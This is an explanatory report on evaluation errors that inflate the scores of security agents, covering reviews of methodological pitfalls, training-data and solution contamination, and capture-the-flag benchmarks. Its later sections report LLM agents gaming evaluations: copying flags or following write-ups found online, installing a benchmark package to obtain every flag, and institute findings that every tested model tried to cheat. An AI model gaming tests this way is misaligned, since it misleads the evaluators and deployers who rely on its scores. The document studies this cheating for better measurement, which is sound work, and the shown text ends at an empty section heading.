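# Evaluation errors that inflate the reported performance of autonomous agents in security tasks

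## What is being measured, and what it means for a score to be inflated

In computer security, an autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Researchers have built agents to defend networks, to alter malicious software until detectors miss it, and to find or exploit flaws in web applications. They report an agent's performance as a score, usually the share of tasks it solved or the total reward it collected. A company may use this score to decide whether to let an agent guard its network, and a government may use it to estimate what an attacker could do with one. If an evaluation error has inflated the score, both will overestimate what the agent can do.

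### Three kinds of task

Researchers mostly study network defence in simulators. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates et al., 2024) introduced one called MiniCAGE, a faster version of the simulator from a public competition, the CAGE 2 challenge. The network has 13 machines, and an intruder with a foothold on one of them tries to reach a critical server. At each step the defending agent can inspect a machine, set up a decoy service on it, remove the intruder, restore the machine to a clean state, or wait. A perfect score is zero, because the agent can only lose points. It loses 0.1 for every ordinary user's machine the intruder controls, 10 each time the intruder disrupts the critical server, and 1 for every restoration, since restoring a machine interrupts its service.

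For the malware task, *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in security, used an environment called AutoRobust. The agent receives a record of what a malicious program did inside a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspect software. It edits entries in that record until a classifier stops labelling the record as malware or 1,000 steps have passed.

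The same team retrained Link, an agent that looks for cross-site scripting flaws in web applications. These flaws let an outsider plant a script in a page, which other visitors' browsers then run. Link's score was the percentage it found of the 32 such flaws in a collection of deliberately vulnerable applications.

### Agents that learn from reward

All three agents learn by deep reinforcement learning (DRL), which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of possible states of the environment, and A is the set of actions open to the agent (53 for the MiniCAGE defender). The reward function R assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state, given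 the current state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards receive.

At step t the environment is in state s_t, the agent's policy picks an action a_t, and the environment returns a reward r_t and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected discounted return:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The discount factor, γ, strongly affects how much weight a defender gives to future penalties. McFadden and colleagues trained their MiniCAGE defenders with γ = 0.99, so a 10-point penalty a hundred steps ahead counts as 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 points, in the current decision. With γ = 0.95, the value they used for Link, the same penalty would count as 0.06 points, and a defender would have almost no incentive to stop a slow intruder.

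An MDP rests on the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the agent sees the state, which is seldom true in security tasks. An intruder may hold stolen passwords without the defender knowing, so a compromised network can look the same as an uncompromised one even though the two call for different actions. An attacker, similarly, has to map a network without a plan of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers partial observability a reasonable assumption for both sides. The partially observable version of an MDP, the POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function O(o | s, a), the probability that the agent observes o in state s after action a. The agent then needs some form of memory, because only its earlier observations can hint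 at what the latest one leaves out.

A simulator's designers choose how much the agent sees. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) reports that the defender in the original CAGE 2 simulator observes every attacker move by default. Oesch and colleagues added detection probabilities that they considered realistic: 50% for the creation of a new user account, 15% for a new process, and 5% for a new session. They warn that an agent may fail on a real network if it trained with better odds of detection than that network offers.

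The MDP also simplifies the problem by allowing only one decision-maker, so the transition function has to include any simulated attacker as part of the environment. This does no harm while the attacker follows a fixed script, but a human intruder who meets resistance will try something else. Palmer and colleagues therefore prefer a Markov game for network defence, in which each player has its own actions and rewards.

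### Agents built on language models

An LLM agent uses a large language model that may never have been trained on the task. A surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model requests the use of a tool, and the harness carries out the request in the environment and sends back the result. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. An automatic check, called the grader, then determines whether the task counts as solved.

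An agent's score reflects the performance of the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, which records every message, tool call and result, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

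Security benchmarks for LLM agents mostly take one of two forms. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the agent must find a secret string, the flag. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes flags that a model can reach by, for example, reverse-engineering compiled code or exploiting a vulnerability in a simulated system. The grader checks whether the string the agent submits matches the flag. The other form starts from a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench, for instance, gives the agent a web application with a known flaw, and its grader checks for signs of one of several listed kinds of damage.

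A string comparison doesn't check how the agent got the flag, and a check for damage may not establish that the damage came through the flaw in question. NIST, the US standards agency, asks that tasks and scoring functions capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion by the model being tested. Subversion is unusually hard to prevent in security tasks. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that an agent skilled at finding unintended ways into a system can use the same skill on the benchmark.

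### When a score counts as inflated

A score is inflated if it is higher than the agent would earn under the conditions the claim is about, so the same score can be sound for one claim and inflated for another. In a July 2026 test, AISI left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models. Those conditions suited that purpose, but the results would probably be inflated as a measure of what the public can get from the same models. AutoRobust's results can be misread in a similar way. Success there shows that a classifier misjudges an edited record, but not that a working malicious program would escape detection.

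*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound evaluation. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested (task validity), and the grader should pass the result if and only if the agent completed the task (outcome validity). A failure of either can inflate a score. Even when both hold, the score can still be too high if it is used to support a claim about systems that are better guarded than those in the test.

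Inflation also covers more than cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. A DRL defender that beats a weak scripted attacker has done what its designers asked and exploited no such gap, but its score may still be inflated.

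A hypothetical example shows where the errors enter. Suppose a team builds an LLM agent and tests it on 50 web applications, each with one vulnerability from the CVE catalogue, and the agent exploits 30. The team announces that its agent can exploit 60% of known flaws in business web applications, six times as many as an ordinary scanner, which found 5.

The model's training data covered much of the public web, including accounts of how to exploit some of these flaws, and three of the agent's successes in an average run come from such accounts. The applications were easier to attack than a business's would be, because the team installed them with their input filters off. Nobody was defending them either, whereas staff or software at a real company might notice hundreds of strange requests and block them. The grader passes any attempt in which the application stops responding, and four successes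 in an average run are crashes unrelated to the listed flaw. The baseline scanner had ten minutes per application, while the agent had four hours; with equal time, the scanner finds 12 flaws. The team ran the whole test five times, with the agent solving 30, 26, 24, 23 and 22 tasks, and reported the best run.

The average run solved 25 tasks. Excluding the four crashes and the three recalled answers leaves 18, or 36%. The agent might have solved some of those seven properly, so 36% is a minimum for these applications as the team set them up. The effect of the missing filters and defenders can't be subtracted in the same way. To measure it, the team would have to add them and run the test again. The scanner's short allowance didn't change the agent's score, but it did distort the comparison between the two. The corrected comparison is 18 tasks to 12, which makes the agent one and a half times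 as good as the scanner, rather than six times as the team had announced.

### Errors that lower a score, and omissions

Evaluation errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues trace false successes to shortcuts and false failures to tasks that are impossible as set. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, they found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section had broken because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. It scored 95% after the benchmark was repaired and the scaffold was replaced with a less restrictive one, so the bugs account for only part of the rise. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI's review of 6,390 records of its own tests,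 reports refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make an agent fail a task it is able to do.

Link provides an example from DRL. Its designers had merged several features of the agent's attempts into single values, so different attempts looked identical to the agent. When McFadden and colleagues gave each feature its own value, the share of flaws found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. The 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs overlap widely (59.4 to 90.9 and 76.7 to 94.0), so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the designers had accidentally introduced partial observability, and it seems to have held the agent back.

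A single error can inflate some models' scores and deflate others'. According to Anthropic, some tasks from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, told agents to reach a stated threshold, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

Omitting details from a paper does not change the score, but it leaves readers unable to judge it. A paper may state that its agent earns rewards for detecting attacks and penalties for false alarms without giving their sizes, although McFadden and colleagues note that different sizes can produce vastly different behaviour. A paper on LLM agents may name a model but not its version, even though the provider has served several versions under the same name.

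*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models in security research, lists faults that affect scores in different ways. Test data that leaks into training raises scores. Truncating long inputs tends to lower them, because the flaw may be in the part that is cut off. About 49% of the vulnerable functions the reviewers examined were longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), which is a common limit. An ambiguous model name doesn't change the score, but it prevents others from reproducing the result. The reviewers could mark a fault as "unclear from text". McFadden and colleagues had no such label and settled ambiguous cases in the paper's favour, though they also counted missing settings as faults. Both reviews found faults in every paper they examined, but neither result is a count of inflated scores, because some of the faults don't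 raise scores.

### Percentage points and relative change

The invented agent's score fell from 60% to 36%. This is a fall of 24 percentage points, or a relative fall of 40%, because 24 is 40% of 60. Relative to the corrected score, the team overstated its result by 67%, because 24 is 67% of 36. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "40%" cannot work out the original and corrected scores.

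Published work mixes these measures. McFadden and colleagues tested an agent that looks for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's input alter a website's database queries. It found 88.5% of the flaws in applications that did not clean their input and 41.1% in applications that did. They call this a "47.4% drop", but it is a drop of 47.4 percentage points, or 53.6% in relative terms. Their "10.1%" improvement for Link is also in points, and the relative improvement is 13.4%. Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that their checklist cut the overestimation of performance on CVE-Bench by 33%, but they explain only in the introduction that this figure is absolute, meaning 33 points. They also write in the abstract that the errors in agent benchmarks reach up to 100% "in relative terms". A 100% overestimate means that the true score is zero if the base is the reported score, or half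 the reported score if the base is the true score.

Relative change is least useful when the score is a sum of rewards, because it depends on the starting score the designers chose. A MiniCAGE defender whose score falls from −20 to −40 has doubled its losses. If the designers had started every game at 100 points, the same play would have taken the score from 80 to 60, a fall of a quarter.

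## How common these errors are in published research

McFadden and colleagues examined 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security and found an average of 5.8 methodological faults per paper, of which about three were clear and the rest partial. About half of the clear faults can inflate a score, and the other half mainly make a result hard to check.

### Choosing and judging the papers

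The team searched three academic databases and found 1,603 distinct papers. It kept the 363 that appeared in a highly ranked venue, or that came from a reputable publisher and averaged more than ten citations a year. It then kept only the papers that presented the direct application of DRL to a security problem as their main contribution. That left 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025.

Fifteen of the 66 create inputs that mislead a classifier, such as altered malware. Ten concern web security or fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail), seven concern network defence, and six concern penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). Another 19 detect intrusions or malware, which can be done without a series of actions. The last nine deal with industrial control systems, blockchains and hardware.

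McFadden and colleagues drew up a list of 11 recurring faults, which they call pitfalls, after a pilot reading of 37 of the papers. Two reviewers then judged each of the 66 papers independently, marking every pitfall as present, partially present or not present. They agreed at first on 81.5% of these judgements. Two people will agree on some labels by luck, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

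κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both reviewers had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The team's kappa was 0.712, which implies a chance agreement of about 36% and counts as "substantial" on the usual scale. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and chose the milder label where the evidence remained ambiguous.

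The reviewers agreed less on some of the pitfalls that matter most for inflated scores. For 17 of the 66 papers, they initially disagreed about whether an agent's success came from what it had learned.

### The 11 pitfalls

McFadden and colleagues group the pitfalls by stage of work: modelling the environment, training the agent, evaluating it and deploying it. The last column of the table divides them by their main effect on a reported score.

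| Pitfall | The fault | Fully present | Partially present | Either | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy convergence | No evidence that the policy had stabilised when training ended | 28 (42.4%) | 19 (28.8%) | 71.2% | Hard to check |
| Hyperparameter reporting | Training settings or network design missing | 21 (31.8%) | 24 (36.4%) | 68.2% | Hard to check |
| Variance analysis | No analysis of how results vary between training runs | 38 (57.6%) | 6 (9.1%) | 66.7% | Hard to check |
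| Partial observability | Agent treated as if it saw the full state, with no remedy | 20 (30.3%) | 20 (30.3%) | 60.6% | Can raise score |
| MDP specification | States, actions, rewards or transitions left unclear | 4 (6.1%) | 35 (53.0%) | 59.1% | Hard to check |
| Non-stationarity | No allowance for attackers, defenders or systems that change | 23 (34.8%) | 13 (19.7%) | 54.5% | Can raise score |
| Gain attribution | Success may come from the environment's design, not the learned policy | 15 (22.7%) | 18 (27.3%) | 50.0% | Can raise score |
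| Application motivation | No good case for using DRL over existing methods | 8 (12.1%) | 21 (31.8%) | 43.9% | Hard to check |
| Environment complexity | Contrived or oversimplified environment | 12 (18.2%) | 15 (22.7%) | 40.9% | Can raise score |
| Modelling correctness | MDP does not match the real security task | 17 (25.8%) | 6 (9.1%) | 34.8% | Can raise score |
| Underlying assumptions | Requirements that no real deployment could meet | 10 (15.2%) | 9 (13.6%) | 28.8% | Can raise score |

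The average of 5.8 faults per paper includes both full and partial faults. The "fully present" column totals 196, or 3.0 per paper, and the "partially present" column totals 186, or 2.8 per paper. A partial fault can be quite small. For example, 35 of the 39 papers with a fault in MDP specification left only part of the definition unclear, most often the state space.

The team also applied the two labels inconsistently. Under its rules, a fault that a paper acknowledges but doesn't fix counts as partial, yet six of the 15 papers marked "fully present" for gain attribution had acknowledged the problem.

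### Which pitfalls can raise a score

An oversimplified environment can raise an agent's score, and so can an unrealistic assumption, such as letting a malware-altering agent query its target detector without limit. Papers that ignored non-stationarity usually did so by keeping the other party's behaviour fixed, as when a defender faces the same unchanging attacker throughout. A badly modelled task can reward the wrong behaviour. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defender that earns high rewards by locking every account, which would make the network useless to its owners.

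Gain attribution concerns who or what deserves credit for an agent's score. The score may be accurate, but it overstates what training achieved if the designers gave the agent actions that often succeed even when chosen at random.

Partial observability can raise a score if the simulator reveals more than a real network would, or lower it if the agent lacks information it could have had, as seems to have happened with Link.

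These six pitfalls make up 97 of the 196 "fully present" labels, or about 1.5 per paper. The other five make up 99 and include the three most common pitfalls in the table. An agent whose training stopped too early may well have scored lower than it could have. A single training run may be lucky or unlucky, so not repeating it inflates published scores only if researchers tend to publish the lucky runs. The application motivation pitfall doesn't change the agent's score, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a simpler method would have done as well. Eight papers gave no good reason to prefer DRL, and 17 more gave only a theoretical one, so 25 of the 66 lacked an experimental comparison to justify the choice.

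The published counts don't show how many of the 66 papers reported an inflated score. McFadden and colleagues withhold the labels for individual papers because they want to criticise common practice, not particular researchers, so outsiders can't check the labels against the papers or see how the faults cluster. The 97 clear faults that could raise a score could all belong to the same 23 papers, or every paper could have at least one, so the share of papers with such a fault could be anywhere from 35% to 100%.

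The choice of pitfalls probably pushes the average up. The team listed faults that kept recurring in the 37 pilot papers, then included those papers in the totals. The 29 papers it added later would be a fairer test of the list, but the published figures combine the two groups. The percentages also may not apply to less prominent papers, because prominent ones may be more careful or make more ambitious claims.

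The team also excluded systems in which several agents learn at once, reasoning that these need different formulations and analysis. This leaves a gap for network defence, which Palmer and colleagues prefer to treat as a game between several decision-makers.

### Two reviews of other machine learning in security

Evertz and colleagues similarly reviewed research on language models. They examined 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to the method. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls, with two researchers assigned to each paper. Every paper had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present.

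The most common by far was an imprecise model name, fully present in 53 papers. This fault, which doesn't raise scores, accounts for about 40% of all the "present" labels in the review. The counts for the other eight were much lower:

- leakage of test data into training: 15 papers
- inputs cut off because they were too long for the model: 14
- conclusions about one model extended to others without testing: 14
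- results that may depend on the wording of the prompt: 13
- training on text that another model wrote: 10
- unchecked labels produced by a language model: 8
- reliance on features unrelated to the task: 4
- training data from the internet with no check for tampering: 3

Leakage is the item on this list most likely to inflate a score, but how often it occurs is uncertain. Besides the 15 papers, the reviewers marked five as partly affected and 27 as "likely" affected. They used "likely" when, for example, the test data had been public before the model's training data was collected. This makes leakage plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. When the team tested seven models for memorization of one public dataset, it found none.

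The 72 papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers rated as at least likely. They discussed 60% of the cases involving labels from a language model, but never mentioned imprecise model names. Because some of the pitfalls were rated only "likely", some of those left undiscussed may not have been present.

The reviewers' labels were also less consistent than those in the DRL review, with an average agreement of 0.55 on a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa. Evertz and colleagues found about 3.6 pitfalls per paper, counting partial and likely cases. This figure is lower than the DRL review's, but that doesn't mean research on language models is sounder than research on DRL. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the reviews differed in their lists of pitfalls, their labels, and how consistently reviewers applied them.

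Both teams built on a 2022 review of older machine-learning methods. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from the previous decade of the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, in which the data doesn't represent real conditions, was the most common and affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, in which a model learns from information it would not have in practice, affected 73%. The papers' authors had discussed 22% of the instances of these pitfalls.

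Arp and colleagues also asked the reviewed papers' authors what they thought of the findings. Forty-nine of the 135 they contacted replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. All of those who replied accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, but on average they agreed with only 63% of the reviewers' findings. They may have been more sympathetic than those who didn't reply, so agreement among all the authors could be lower.

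Most of the papers in these two reviews are not about agents. Of the 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues read, 38 study the security or safety of language models themselves. The others use models to find or repair vulnerabilities, test software or write secure code. None of the review's six topic categories is network defence or penetration testing. Arp and colleagues mostly covered classifiers, such as malware detectors. Both reviews show that evaluation faults are widespread in security research, but their percentages can't be applied to agents.

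The frequency of a fault also does not indicate how much it changes a score, and the effect can depend on the measure used. Arp and colleagues demonstrated this with sampling bias in Android malware detection, where datasets tend to combine harmless apps from Google's store with malicious ones from Chinese stores. They tested the features of a detector called DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google's store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps made up ten-elevenths of the data. Recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector caught, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%.

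### Reviews of LLM agents

Reviews of research on LLM agents mainly describe how researchers run their evaluations and do not count errors as McFadden and colleagues did. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 19 papers describing 18 LLM systems for penetration testing. Its findings suggest that some of the DRL pitfalls are common here too. All the systems faced fixed challenges with no defender, and all but two of the papers tested the agent against single machines, although real intruders often have to cross a network. Only six of the 18 evaluations recorded how far an agent got on the tasks it failed. In every paper, the authors themselves analysed their system's errors.

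In the broadest of these reviews, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. They recorded the datasets, measures and baselines that each paper explicitly described, and concluded that researchers often evaluate their agents in ways that can't be compared. Abdelnabi and colleagues state that security benchmarks typically report a single run or an average, which hides how much an agent's results vary, but they don't count how many benchmarks do this.

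The stronger evidence on LLM agents comes from audits of particular benchmarks. An audit can measure how much a fault changes a score, but not how many papers share the fault.

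## Answers the agent has already seen or can look up

An agent can pass a security test by repeating an answer that somebody else worked out. After a capture-the-flag competition, players often post write-ups of their solutions, sometimes including the flag. When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, they publish the fixed code. Many of the answers to a benchmark built from old competitions or known vulnerabilities are therefore on the public internet, and an agent that uses them will probably score higher than it would on new problems of the same difficulty.

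### Two routes to a published answer

Training-data contamination occurs when the model's training data included the test tasks or their solutions, so the model may reproduce an answer from memory, even without network access. Solution contamination occurs when the agent finds the answer during the test, either online or in files left in the environment.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that solution contamination can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Suppose a developer stops collecting training data in January, and a competition takes place in March. The model can't have memorised the March flags, but if an evaluator runs the challenges in June with internet access, the agent can read write-ups that players posted in April. Cutting off the internet blocks online write-ups but has no effect on those the model saw in training. A competition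 that is still running avoids both problems, provided nobody has yet published the solutions.

Evaluators often can't check for training-data contamination directly, since many developers no longer disclose what they trained on. A benchmark's designers can include a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers filter the tasks out of training data, but write-ups that other people post without the string can still get through. Evertz and colleagues recommend using test data from after the model's training cutoff. If a benchmark spans the cutoff, they suggest comparing the model's scores on tasks from before and after it. They write that a significant drop on the newer tasks may indicate the absence of leakage. This appears to be a mistake, because leakage would cause a drop, though so would harder new tasks.

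### Old challenges and live competitions

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared how two existing CTF agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, performed on old and new challenges. Each agent was run with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The old challenges were 180 from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The new ones came from five online competitions in July and August 2025, which had 176 challenges in total, judging by the published percentages. A challenge counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded (pass@3), and each attempt could cost about $3.

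Entering six agents as six teams would have distorted the competitions' scoreboards, so the researchers built a system that let the agents share one team account. The system tracked each agent's progress separately, so a challenge that one agent had solved still looked unsolved to the others. It sent the competition only the first correct flag for each challenge.

| Model | Agent | Old benchmark | Live competitions |
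|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| All six pairs | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Every pair did at least twice as well on the old challenges as on the live ones. The dates are consistent with training-data contamination, because the models' knowledge ends between April 2024 and early 2025, after all the old competitions and before all the live ones. But the live challenges may instead have been harder.

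Lee and colleagues estimated difficulty from CTFtime, a website that gives each competition a weight based on participation, results and players' votes. The old competitions have a mean weight of 31.6 and the live ones 39.6, so by this measure the live ones were harder on average. Two live competitions, UIUCTF (69.4) and SekaiCTF (55.0), account for the difference. The other three have weights of about 24.6, below the old average, and supplied 108 of the 176 live challenges.

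A rough check shows that the two hardest competitions can't explain the whole gap. The six pairs had 66 successes in the live competitions. Even if all 66 had come from the three competitions with low weights, the success rate there would have been 66 out of 648 (108 challenges times six pairs), or 10.2%, which is still below 14.4%.

The check depends on the accuracy of the weights, which describe whole competitions and give little information about individual challenges. The live competitions may also have had a different mix of challenge types from the old benchmark. On the old benchmark, the agents solved 27% of the miscellaneous challenges but only 5% of those in forensics, so a competition with more forensics would produce a lower score even without contamination. Researchers had also evaluated similar agents on old CTF benchmarks and may have tuned their designs to suit them. Each pair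 solved only 9 to 17 live challenges, and the competitions ended before the team could repeat the runs. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

To try to isolate the effect of memory, the team added an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt: "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." The prompt also instructed the agent to rely on its own reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available, so the team tested only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 180 old challenges. Their combined number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%). GPT-4.1 went from 26 to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18.

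Lee and colleagues infer that a significant portion of D-CIPHER's success on the old benchmark probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions. The instruction is too broad to establish this. Nearly all of a model's security knowledge comes from training, including standard techniques that any competent player would use. An agent that followed the instruction literally would have avoided those techniques too, and would have solved fewer tasks even if it had never seen a write-up. The instruction may also have left some contamination in place, because a model may be unable to distinguish ideas taken from a write-up from general knowledge.

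With the same two models, D-CIPHER solved 5.4% of the live challenges, 8.2 percentage points below its original score on the old benchmark. The instruction lowered that original score by 3.9 points. Even if memory of past solutions caused that whole drop, the other 4.3 points would still have to come from harder live challenges, recall that the instruction didn't prevent, or chance.

Training-data contamination probably inflated these agents' scores on the old benchmark, but the experiments don't show by how much. The result is also hard to apply to newer agents, because the three models date from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger model may remember more write-ups but needs them less to solve the tasks.

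### An agent with a search tool

The same team measured solution contamination by giving D-CIPHER a web search tool. Its score on the old benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 successes in 540 combinations of model and challenge. The logs from the runs with search contained 71 attempts to use published answers. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other eight. On one challenge it installed the benchmark's software package, which gave it access to every flag in the collection.

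Published answers could account for the entire rise of 11.5 percentage points. If all 71 attempts succeeded, each on a different challenge, removing them would leave 59 solved challenges, slightly fewer than the agent solved without search. But some attempts may have failed or repeated a challenge, and the agent might have solved some of those challenges unaided. The rise therefore combines copied answers with whatever the agent gained from legitimate research.

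The prompt also made copying more likely. It required the agent's plan to begin with a web search, and its example plan told the agent to research "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. Lee and colleagues defend the opening search by arguing that human players usually start the same way. They describe one challenge on which the agent found a general guide to exploitation techniques and applied it, as a player might. The original D-CIPHER solved that challenge without searching.

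### Why CAISI counted so few cases

CAISI found far fewer cases when it examined transcripts of its own past tests on Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges from professional-level competitions. GPT-5 had solved challenges by finding flags or walkthroughs online three times, and OpenAI's earlier o3 had done so once. CAISI found no such case for any other model. Agents had also found one flag that someone had accidentally left in a task's configuration file. Hamin and Edelman put successful online cheating at 0.3% of the Cybench logs and call this a lower bound. Four cases at that rate imply roughly 1,300 logs.

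CAISI's 0.3% and the 11.5-point rise in *CTFusion* measure different things. CAISI's figure is the share of all logs, including failed attempts, in which a reviewer confirmed that an agent succeeded by using an online answer. The *CTFusion* figure is the difference between two agents' scores, so it includes any legitimate benefit from searching. The tests also gave agents different access to the internet. CAISI's logs came from tests it had run for other purposes, in which agents went online through general programming tools, while Lee and colleagues gave their agent a search tool and told it to use that tool first. Successful copying was rare in CAISI's tests, but an evaluator using a different prompt and tools could see much more of it on the same benchmark.

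For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. They gave every agent web search and page-reading tools, and in the baseline test they set no rule against looking up answers. The agents passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers together found signs of cheating in 78 of the passes, almost all of them involving web searches. Counting those 78 as failures lowers the pass rate to 26.1%.

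This audit defined cheating more broadly than CAISI did. A search counted as cheating if the agent named the competition or asked for a write-up in its query, even if it found nothing useful. Searches for general techniques did not count. Some of the 78 passes may therefore have been the agent's own work. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that rules against cheating may already have reduced cheating rates in other evaluators' tests.

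The 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% is a poor estimate of how much cheating inflated the scores, because an agent that looks up an answer may be able to solve the challenge without it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges in the baseline test, but only eight without signs of cheating, so the researchers describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. When they told it not to search for the flag or solution, it passed 20 challenges, all without signs of cheating.

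The same pattern appears across the 21 of 22 models whose runs under this instruction were valid. At baseline, they passed 42.4% of the challenges and solved 26.9% cleanly. With the instruction, they solved 36.0% cleanly. Unless the instruction itself improved the agents' work, published answers had therefore raised the average pass rate by at most about six points, not by the 15-point gap between the two baseline rates. A sterner prompt, which threatened automatic failure and listed forbidden actions, reduced the number of cheated passes further, from 30 to 11, and all 22 models together solved 34.4% cleanly under it. Each model attempted each challenge only once under each prompt, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by four challenges through chance, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single models.

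In the CTFusion experiment, Lee and colleagues told their agent not to use what it had learned in training, which could also suppress ordinary security knowledge. Kouremetis and colleagues prohibited only particular actions, such as searching for solutions, and the average number of clean solves went up. This narrower prohibition avoids that risk, but it can't stop a model from recalling a flag.

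AISI sets a scope and rules for each task, which may partly explain why it saw a lower rate of attempted cheating by GPT-5.4 than Kouremetis and colleagues did with no rule. Every model AISI checked still attempted to cheat some of the time, in some cases by searching online for solutions. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues recorded attempts by the model on 56.5% of tasks with no rule, 30.4% with the simple instruction and 8.7% with the stern one. The two teams used different tasks and definitions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. AISI's rate covers attempts of every kind, whether or not they succeeded, and doesn't measure inflation in its published scores, which it releases only after staff have reviewed the transcripts.

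### How much a leak can raise a score

None of these experiments controlled what the models had seen in training. Evertz and colleagues controlled this with CodeT5+, a small language model for code, which they trained to classify functions as vulnerable or safe. They set aside 20% of each of three public datasets as a test set, then trained further copies of the model with a growing share of the test set mixed into the training data.

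They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Leaking 20% of the test set raised it by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. A model that memorised the leaked functions but learned little from them about the others would produce roughly this pattern.

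The experiment shows that a partial leak can noticeably raise a score, but it tested classifiers rather than agents. The classifier gave each function one of two labels, and the team trained it on the leaked examples ten times over. A large language model may see a write-up only once among an enormous number of other documents, and an agent that half remembers a solution still has to carry out the steps. An agent that remembers the flag, however, can skip them. The gain of 0.08 to 0.11 therefore can't be used to correct agents' scores.

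Evertz and colleagues found no memorisation of PrimeVul, one of the three datasets, in seven larger models. PrimeVul contains real vulnerabilities from well-known C and C++ projects. The researchers gave each model the first half of a function, or of a developer's message describing a code change, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the 100 functions or 100 messages, even approximately. This makes word-for-word memorisation of the dataset unlikely, but a model might still recall roughly how developers fixed a flaw.

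### Agents that reproduce published patches

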